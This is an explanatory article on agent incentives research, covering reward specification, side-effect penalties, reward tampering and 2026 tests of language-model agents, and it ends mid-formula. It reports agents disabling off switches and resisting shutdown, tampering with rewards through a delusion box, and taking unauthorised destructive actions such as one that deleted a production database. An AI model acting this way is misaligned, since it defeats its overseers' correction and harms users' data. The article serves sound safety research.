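# Agent incentives research: how reward specifications shape what AI agents are motivated to do

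## What an incentive is and how the question arose

Agent incentives research is a branch of AI safety that studies what an objective gives an AI system reason to do in a particular environment. Most of its cases concern behaviour that nobody asked for, such as a cleaning robot that breaks things as it works, or a recommender system that shifts its users' opinions because predictable users click more. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an early statement of the theory from the AI laboratory DeepMind, starts from the idea that a goal and an environment together induce secondary objectives, which it calls incentives. Designers can look for these incentives early, and the DeepMind researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as zac_kenton says the aim is to identify risks before anyone trains the agent.

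### States, actions and rewards

The examples come mostly from reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. The system is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a robot might be the positions of the robot and every object in the room. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

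Rewards arrive at different times, so adding them up needs a convention. The usual one is a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then its expected discounted total,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

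where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. There can be several.

One more quantity comes up constantly. The action value, or Q-value, is the total that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right].$$

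Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ ranges over the actions available in $s'$. An agent with the right Q-values needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest Q-value.

### The vase

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side of a room and loses 1 point for every step. A vase stands in the way. The straight route takes 4 steps and smashes the vase, and the route around it takes 6. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the straight route totals 10 − 4 = 6 points and the detour 10 − 6 = 4. These totals are the Q-values, at the starting point, of the first step along each route. Every optimal policy breaks the vase, although the reward function contains no term for vases. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first step counted in full, the totals are about 3.85 and 1.22, so discounting slightly widens the gap.

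Versions of this example have appeared in the literature since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The paper argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. The advantage in the numbers above is 2 points, but a hundredth of a point would produce the same behaviour.

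The obvious fix is to penalize the robot for breaking the vase. A penalty of 3 lowers the straight route's score to 3 points, so the detour wins with 4. This works for vases, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the same robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, describes a double burden on the designer, who has to specify both what the agent should do and what it should not do.

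### What counts as an incentive

In this literature, an incentive is usually a feature of behaviour that all optimal policies share. If the penalty for breaking the vase is exactly 2, both routes total 4, so some optimal policies break the vase and others spare it. The robot then has no incentive either way. Under a looser definition, which required only that some optimal policy behave in a certain way, a reward function that gives zero for everything would create an incentive to do anything at all, because every policy is optimal under it.

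*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the strict form in one of its central definitions: there is a response incentive on a variable if all optimal policies respond to changes in it. Some related concepts instead compare the best achievable total in two situations, such as with and without an extra piece of information.

Under this definition, an incentive depends on both the reward function and the environment. If the vase were a metre to the left, the agent would have no incentive to break it, even with the same reward function. Reading the reward function alone will therefore often not reveal the problem.

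It also covers two different cases. The robot gains nothing by breaking the vase, since its total would still be 6 if the vase were rubber and bounced out of the way. But if a closed door blocked the only route, the robot would have to open it to collect its 10 points. Opening the door would then be an instrumental goal, something the agent brings about because it helps achieve something else. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also distinguish control as an instrumental goal from control as a side effect in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. Both can do harm, but they call for different remedies.

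### Three questions that are easy to run together

What the designer wanted, what the objective rewards, and what a trained agent pursues are separate questions. In the vase room, the designer wanted the agent to cross without damaging the furniture, but the objective rewards crossing quickly.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built the difference between those two into a set of small test environments. Each has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaved safely, as intended. A performance function for the vase room might give the detour its 4 points and take 10 off the straight route for breaking the vase, leaving −4. The robot, seeing only its reward, would still go straight through.

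The everyday notion of a side effect depends on the same difference. *Measuring side effects* (Krakovna, 2019) defines side effects as disruptions that are unnecessary for achieving the objective, such as breaking a vase while delivering a box, but not breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that breaking the vase is unnecessary because the agent could just go around it. That is true if the task is to cross the room, as people understand it, but the agent has to break the vase to score 6.

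What a trained agent pursues is a separate question from what its objective rewards. A robot that learns by trial and error may find the detour first, never try the straight line, and leave the vase alone for reasons unrelated to its reward function. Incentive analysis mostly concerns what the objective rewards, and it assumes an agent that optimises perfectly. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their 2019 paper and call it almost always unrealistic. They argue that systems approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent, so describing that behaviour gives a clue to what an agent strives towards. This is a reasonable argument for studying perfectly rational agents, but it leaves open how closely any given trained system resembles one, a question researchers took up in earnest from 2022.

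### Decision analysis and the price of knowing

The formal tools predate the worry about AI and came from people who advise on business and engineering decisions. In 1966 Ronald Howard of Stanford University founded what he called information value theory, which calculates how much money it is worth spending to learn something before making a decision. *The Value of Information in War*, an introductory article on the subject, uses the example of buying an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so the expected loss without an umbrella is $50. If an umbrella costs $20, the best choice without a forecast is to buy one. With a perfect forecast, one buys an umbrella only when heavy rain is coming, at an average cost of $2. The forecast is therefore worth up to $18, but it would be worth nothing if it could not change the decision.

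Decision analysts later defined a matching value of control. Ross Shachter and David Heckerman explained it as the most someone should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain quantity, such as the rain. To keep track of larger problems, analysts drew influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the decision, the uncertain quantities and the payoff, and arrows showing how these depend on each other. The analysis was meant to help a person make a decision. Much of the mathematical work on the diagrams aimed to show which observations that person could safely ignore, because ignoring them speeds up the search for the best policy.

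### Drives, delusion boxes and a cleaning robot

Concern about what AI systems might have reason to do developed separately. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared the following year in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as a transcript (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro made the case with a chess-playing robot, though the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess. Actions that lead to its being off therefore score very badly by its own measure, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent them. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because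 these are useful for almost any goal.

This is the idea of instrumental goals in its most general form. Omohundro claimed that some incentives arise for nearly every goal, unlike the vase robot's, which comes from one reward function in one room. He argued this informally and did not specify exactly which goals are exceptions or what the environment has to be like. Mathematical results on those questions came more than a decade later.

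Omohundro also saw that the wording of a goal matters. If the chess robot's goal is to make its internal count of wins as large as possible, it doesn't need to play, since it can just increase the count. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats refused food and pressed a button that stimulated their pleasure centres through wires. Omohundro proposed stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

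In 2011 Ring and Orseau showed how much that answer requires in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They modelled an idealised agent on AIXI, a theoretical construction that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. They gave the agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and its inputs that it can program as it likes. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its input, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever.

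The calculation is short. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first exceeds the second once

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box is there, if not sooner.

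Ring and Orseau made the same kind of argument about three other agents: one that sought to reach a goal, one that sought to predict its inputs and one that sought to gain knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeker had reason to stop using the box, because it would learn nothing about the outside world from faked inputs. The goal-seeker's goal was a condition on its observations, and an agent that can write its own observations can meet any such condition without changing anything in the world. Omohundro's remedy therefore needs a goal defined on the world itself, which is much harder to give to a machine that knows the world only through sensors.

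Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaved exactly like an agent whose sole aim was to keep its own code intact. It already had maximum reward, so it only had to preserve the arrangement that supplied it. Omohundro had used a chess robot to illustrate the same self-protection drive. They presented most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

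*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* applied the subject to ordinary machine learning. Amodei and colleagues, most of them then at Google Brain or OpenAI, argued that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. They classified accidents by where the design goes wrong, and traced two problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, to a wrong objective function. A robot that knocks over a vase while doing its task causes a negative side effect. In reward hacking, the agent uses a trick to satisfy the objective as written but not as intended. For example, a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none. They also argued that a general remedy for side effects was worth seeking, because side effects are similar across very different tasks. Both painting robots and cleaning robots, for instance, should avoid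 knocking over furniture. One candidate remedy was a penalty on changes to the environment.

### From advising a decision-maker to predicting an agent

By the late 2010s, researchers had raised a number of worries about agents' incentives, each with its own argument or purpose-built mathematical model. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues criticized the earlier work for this and proposed influence diagrams as a common language. In *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, a talk given in Cambridge in January 2019, Everitt (2019) presented the approach as a way to read off a diagram what a machine-learning system has an incentive to observe or influence.

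Predicting what an agent has reason to do uses nearly the same mathematics as advising a person on a decision. In the umbrella example, an analyst tells a client that a forecast is worth up to $18. If a machine makes the purchases instead, with the objective of keeping total losses low, its designer can use the same figure to predict that the machine has reason to obtain a forecast and to let its purchases depend on it. The designer would want to know this before switching the machine on if the informative variable were a customer's race or medical history instead of the weather. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues write that they "invert the perspective" of the traditional use. An analyst would delete from the diagram an observation that makes no difference to the best decision, but someone predicting an agent would be reassured to learn that the agent has no reason to use it.

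These diagrams are causal influence diagrams, in which every arrow stands for a cause. In a series of posts on safe AI that introduces them, Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress that incentives capture some of the forces that shape a system's behaviour, without requiring an understanding of its internal workings. The other forces they mention include computing limits and the choice of learning algorithm.

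Economists have studied incentives for much longer than AI researchers have, and their closest counterpart to this research is mechanism design. A mechanism designer writes the rules of an auction or a vote so that people who follow their own interests produce the result the designer wants. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, no one gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. The auctioneer cannot set the bidders' preferences and usually cannot see them.

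An AI designer, by contrast, writes the agent's preferences as a reward function and can inspect them at any time. It is hard, though, to work out what they favour in an environment too large to describe in full. A diagram can show whether an agent has any incentive to respond to, say, a command to switch off, but not whether the response will be appropriate. A finer theory of appropriate responses might bring the two fields together. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest that it could be thought of as "causal mechanism design", and they leave it to future work.

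The shared language let DeepMind researchers in 2019 treat side effects and reward tampering as two cases of one task, that of designing an agent's incentives. In reward tampering, an agent gains reward by changing the process that computes the reward or the information that process receives. The conclusion of Everitt and colleagues' paper that year lists both as "fundamentally incentive problems", along with getting an agent to accept correction or interruption.

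The vase room shows why the grouping is natural. Suppose a sensor on the far wall detects the robot's arrival and triggers the 10-point reward, but touching the sensor's cable, one step from where the robot starts, also triggers it. The robot can now take one step and collect 10 − 1 = 9 points. Every optimal policy touches the cable, and none crosses the room. The vase survives, but the penalty of 3 that protected it earlier makes no difference, because crossing the room by the detour still earns only 4. Comparing the totals reveals both faults, and a designer who adds the vase penalty without comparing them again will miss the problem with the sensor.

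## Penalties for side effects and the incentives they create, from 2016

Penalising an agent for breaking a vase doesn't discourage it from damaging anything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general, and over the next few years researchers tried to express this as a formula. Several of the early formulas gave the agent new reasons to misbehave. One led it to take food away from a customer, and another led it to rescue a vase and then destroy it. Much of the research examined which part of a penalty creates which incentive.

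Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a form that covers most of the proposals. At each step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty still lets a kitchen robot break eggs for an omelette if the reward is large enough, but discourages it from breaking a vase to gain a few points by taking a short cut. A flat ban on irreversible actions would be simpler, but it would stop the robot from breaking the eggs.

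### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the room as the robot found it. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is penalized even when a clock's hands move or a person eats lunch, so it has an incentive to prevent any change it can, which researchers call interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a version in 2017 in which nobody ever switches the agent on. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop a person eating lunch, because the person would eat it whether or not the agent acted, so there is no penalty. But suppose a vase is travelling along a conveyor belt towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing,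 so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it on every later step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoided both problems with the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, in the same step that earns the reward, and putting the vase back would not reduce its penalty.

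This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the time of the comparison. When it later breaks, the baseline includes the breakage, because skipping one more action would not have prevented it. To catch these effects, one can simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compare the two futures. These simulations are called inaction rollouts.

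### Measuring the gap

One way to measure the gap is by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, nearer states have a higher reachability. A state that the agent can never reach has 0. The unreachability measure is

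$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t).$$

Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), only irreversible changes count. Any such change raises the measure to its maximum of 1, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If a task requires even one irreversible step, any further damage adds no penalty.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to fix this, averages the loss of access over all $n$ states of the environment, written $x_1$ to $x_n$:

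$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t;x_j) - R(s_t;x_j)\big).$$

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses $k$ auxiliary reward functions, $r_1$ to $r_k$. In the notation of the general form, its measure is

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t)\big|,$$

where $V_i(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ if $r_i$ were its reward. They drew the auxiliary functions at random. Their argument was that an agent that wrecks factory equipment becomes worse at a great many goals, probably including the one its designers should have specified, so preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve the right one too. In one of their gridworlds, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

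The two formulas also differ in that relative reachability penalises only decreases, whereas attainable utility takes the absolute value and so penalises increases too. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind when they penalised an agent for becoming more able. Suppose that someone will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Hiding from that person would leave the agent able to achieve more than it could in the baseline, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding.

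The off-switch example also shows how much rollouts matter. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step on which the agent is still running, with a discount factor of 0.996. Without rollouts, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, because an agent devoted to that auxiliary reward could wait one step and then disable the switch, so it appears to lose almost nothing by waiting. With rollouts, the comparison is with an actual shutdown, and the penalty is $1/(1-0.996) = 250$.

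### A weight for the vase robot

The robot from the vase room scores 6 points by the straight route, which smashes the vase, and 4 by the detour. Under undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise baseline, the detour adds no penalty because walking is reversible. If half the possible states of the room contain a whole vase and half a broken one, smashing the vase makes half of all states permanently unreachable, so $d = \tfrac12$. The straight route then scores $6 - \beta/2$, and the robot takes the detour once $\beta$ exceeds 4.

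If the vase blocks the only way through, the robot scores $6 - \beta/2$ by crossing and 0 by standing still, so it crosses as long as $\beta$ is below 12. Any $\beta$ between 4 and 12 therefore produces sensible behaviour in both rooms.

These figures depend on the other choices. Under the inaction baseline, the robot incurs the penalty on every step from the breakage onward. If it smashes the vase on the second of its four steps, it incurs the penalty three times, and the threshold for going round the vase falls from 4 to 4/3.

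The same arithmetic shows a limit of relative reachability, which rises very little after the first few vases are broken. In a room with many vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, the second a further quarter, and the tenth only one state in 1,024. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states far more than to others.

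### Which choice causes which behaviour

Krakovna and colleagues compared all the combinations in small gridworlds, and also varied the discounting and whether the penalty counted only decreases or all differences. Each agent learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, they chose the weight from 0.1 to 300 that gave the best result on a performance function hidden from the agent. They scaled the results so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad one, and averaged them over 20 runs.

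In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal worth 50 points. It can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, because the agent removed the sushi to stop the customer eating it. Switching to either of the other two baselines removed this interference. Unreachability avoided it even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum throughout and did not affect the agent's choices. DeepMind Safety Research, summarising the results on the Alignment Forum, called this the right behaviour "arguably, for the wrong reason".

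The Vase world is the conveyor belt described above, with 50 points for taking the vase off. The inaction baseline caused offsetting, with scores of 0 for discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability. Undiscounted versions that counted only decreases did not cause offsetting. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so they did not penalize it and the agent had nothing to undo. All the versions that counted differences caused offsetting, because the rescue increases what the agent can reach.

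In the Box environment, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be recovered, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. Both routes are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, the same as no penalty, so the fault lay in the measure and not the baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility came close to 1.

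The Survival environment tests whether an agent will disable its off switch, which otherwise ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties applied only to decreases, and left it alone when they applied to increases too. This agrees with the hiding example.

| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
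|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility interfere | No interference | No interference |
| Vase (conveyor belt) | No offsetting | Offsetting, except in undiscounted versions counting decreases; discounted attainable utility counting decreases was mixed | No offsetting |
| Box | Unreachability puts the box in the corner | Same | Same |
| Survival | Switch left alone | Relative reachability and attainable utility disable the switch if they count decreases | Not run |

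Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise result for Survival because their rollout method assumed a deterministic world. Turner and colleagues tested stepwise attainable utility with rollouts in their own five gridworlds, and the agent left the switch alone and passed the other four tests. The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline, under which Turner's agent disabled the switch unless the weight was above 1. Krakovna's group searched over much larger weights, which may explain the difference.

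Counting differences discourages the agent from opening up new possibilities, including ones that people would welcome. The shutdown result also doesn't hold in general. It failed in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

The measures so far rested on intuition about what counts as impact. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues started from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore paid the agent an auxiliary reward for remaining able to perform future tasks:

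$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, V^*_i(s_T), \qquad V^*_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

Task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps this takes from $s$ under the best policy. $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, set equal for all goal states. $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

On its own, this reward brings interference back. A customer who eats the sushi makes every future task involving the sushi impossible, so the agent does better by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this incentive. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total that policy $\pi$ then collects from the start. Let $\pi'$ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive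 if some policy $\pi$ has

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

In other words, the agent would have a reason to depart from the default even if it had no task at all.

Their solution adds an imaginary reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy since the start and is now in state $s'$. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both have reached the goal, so the value of task $i$ becomes

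$$V^*_i(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right].$$

In a deterministic environment, this is the smaller of the two agents' values. If the customer eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in every deterministic environment $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for all policies $\pi$, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. They left environments with chance events to future work. The deterministic version creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the proof also gave that older measure some theoretical support.

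They ran the baseline from the start of the episode and argued against the stepwise version. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under a baseline that runs from the start, the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is a form of offsetting that people would want.

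The experiments used Sushi, Box, a task with a vase on the shortest path rather than on a conveyor belt, and two puzzles called Soko-coin. In Soko-coin, an agent collecting coins can push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. "Exact" agents computed the values in full, and "network" agents estimated them with a small neural network.

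| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

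Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state helped only when the task required nothing irreversible. In Soko-coin, collecting a coin makes it disappear, so the agent lost that reward anyway and moved the boxes without regard to whether they got stuck. The future-task reward with a baseline removed every side effect in the exact runs, but those runs ran out of memory at three boxes. The network could handle three boxes, but it left about one box stuck per episode.

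### A larger test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a set of large grids based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread. Its designers thought impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large and changeable. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, moving from worlds with dozens of states to worlds with billions.

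The experiment used a single auxiliary reward, which was the output of a small neural network that compressed each view of the grid into one number. The network was trained on what the agent saw while wandering at random. The agent's task was to create or remove certain cells, and it earned nothing for preserving green patterns. Its side-effect score was the distance between the green patterns at the end and those that would have formed without the agent. It was compared with an agent trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

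In the easiest building task, the penalised agent's side effects were 27.8% of PPO's, and it earned more reward than PPO. With more green cells on the grid, its side effects were 63% of PPO's, and it earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, it matched PPO's reward but had only a quarter fewer side effects. In the most chaotic task, where new cells appear at random, its side effects were 39% of PPO's and its reward was 111% of PPO's.

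A naive penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value matched or beat attainable utility at limiting side effects in the three static tasks, though the agent earned less reward. In the chaotic task, the agent with the naive penalty usually earned no reward and wandered about. Attainable utility was therefore the better measure mainly where the world changes by itself.

These are good results for one randomly generated auxiliary reward, but the main runs tested each agent in the same eight worlds it had trained in. Side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds, although they stayed below PPO's. When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's weight high enough, the agent stopped moving.

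### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed the design choices and found problems with each of them. They pointed out that doing nothing is not always safe, since a system that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that if every default outcome is a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An expert could supply a better default, such as staying in the lane, but would have to do so for each task. The future-task paper defended the do-nothing baseline as a description of what happens by default, which doesn't have to be good. That defence addresses whether the agent is to blame for an outcome, but it doesn't help someone who wants to prevent the spill.

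The stepwise baseline removes all offsetting, while the inaction baseline permits all of it. Lindner and colleagues proposed that an agent should be free to reverse the steps it took toward its goal, such as opening a door, but not the consequences of achieving the goal, such as the vase being whole. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested allowing offsetting in general and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues replied that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent still rewarded after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They thought a causal graph could identify the consequences of achieving a goal, an approach close to the later theory of impact incentives.

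Chaotic environments pose a different problem. If moving an arm eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a state far from the baseline. A large penalty weight then stops the agent from acting, while a small one permits real damage along with harmless changes. Armstrong and Levinstein had recommended describing the world more coarsely, but the weather would differ even in a coarse description. They also suggested comparing probabilities, since moving an arm barely changes the chance of a storm. Lindner and colleagues endorsed this second idea but knew of no implementation. The chaotic SafeLife task is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because attainable utility preservation reduced side effects there without stopping the agent from acting. Disturbing a pattern may change what the agent can still achieve much less than it changes the pattern itself.

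None of these measures distinguishes harmful impact from harmless impact. Lindner and colleagues imagined a chemical plant penalized for each kilogram of waste. The penalty would favor a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Well-chosen auxiliary rewards could correct this, but choosing them requires specifying what matters in the environment, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

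The weight is also hard to set. Turner and colleagues had proposed starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In the vase rooms above, a designer who starts at 23 and goes down in steps of 10 would skip the good weights, which run from 4 to 12. At 13, the robot stands still in front of a vase that blocks its way, and at 3, it smashes a vase it could have walked around. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the useful range can be very small, and the designer learns that the weight is too low only when something breaks.

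### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models use tools to send email, change calendars or run commands on a computer. Nobody can list all the states of an office or compute which of them remain reachable. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) traces the concern about side effects back to relative reachability, but notes that researchers have mostly addressed it in language-model agents by testing the agents.

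The most direct test is *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), 201 office tasks each. Every task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. In about half the cases, the damage was visible outside the workspace, for example as an email to a customer. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

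Ambiguous requests produced the highest rate, 38.8%. For example, a user asks the agent to forward "the Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The models were instructed to ask in such cases, but they often guessed. A checker that looks only at the final state may count a lucky guess as a success. If such a checker supplied the reward in training, it would favour guessing over asking, just as the first reward function favoured the straight route through the vase. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The test counts unauthorised changes without weighing their harm, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a misdirected email.

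Other measurements vary with the setting. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a benchmark in which productivity agents took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs. They also cite a study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action, such as a payment, in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid destroying data. It scored 0.88 on the company's test of destructive-action avoidance, up from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, according to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI.

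Training has not eliminated harmful side effects. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collected users' reports from July 2026 about GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a production database was lost when the model ran tests without being asked. In another, a Mac lost nearly all its files during a clean-up. In every case the user had given the model full access without a sandbox. The reports can't be used to estimate how often such side effects occur, but they show how much damage a single one can do.

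Some of the remedies apply the idea of reversibility to tools instead of states. Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool as pure, read, write or destructive, and require the user's confirmation before any destructive call. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipients have read it. Small models trained on these labels learned to confirm before using familiar tools, but this behavior only partly carried over to new tools. *POLAR* (2026) draws on earlier work in reinforcement learning to grade how reversible each tool call is. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites the relative reachability paper, sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes.

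Simply telling a model to confirm its actions also reduces collateral damage. In a smaller study within *Task Success Is Not Enough*, this policy reduced it by 52–71% in three models but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13–17 percentage points.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the whole structure of attainable utility preservation. They replaced the auxiliary rewards with overseers, which can be any scoring functions, such as smaller language models that rate a proposed action for safety. Let $q_i(s,a)$ be the score that overseer $i$ gives to action $a$, and let $a_0$ be a cautious fallback action. The system picks the action with the highest value of

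$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

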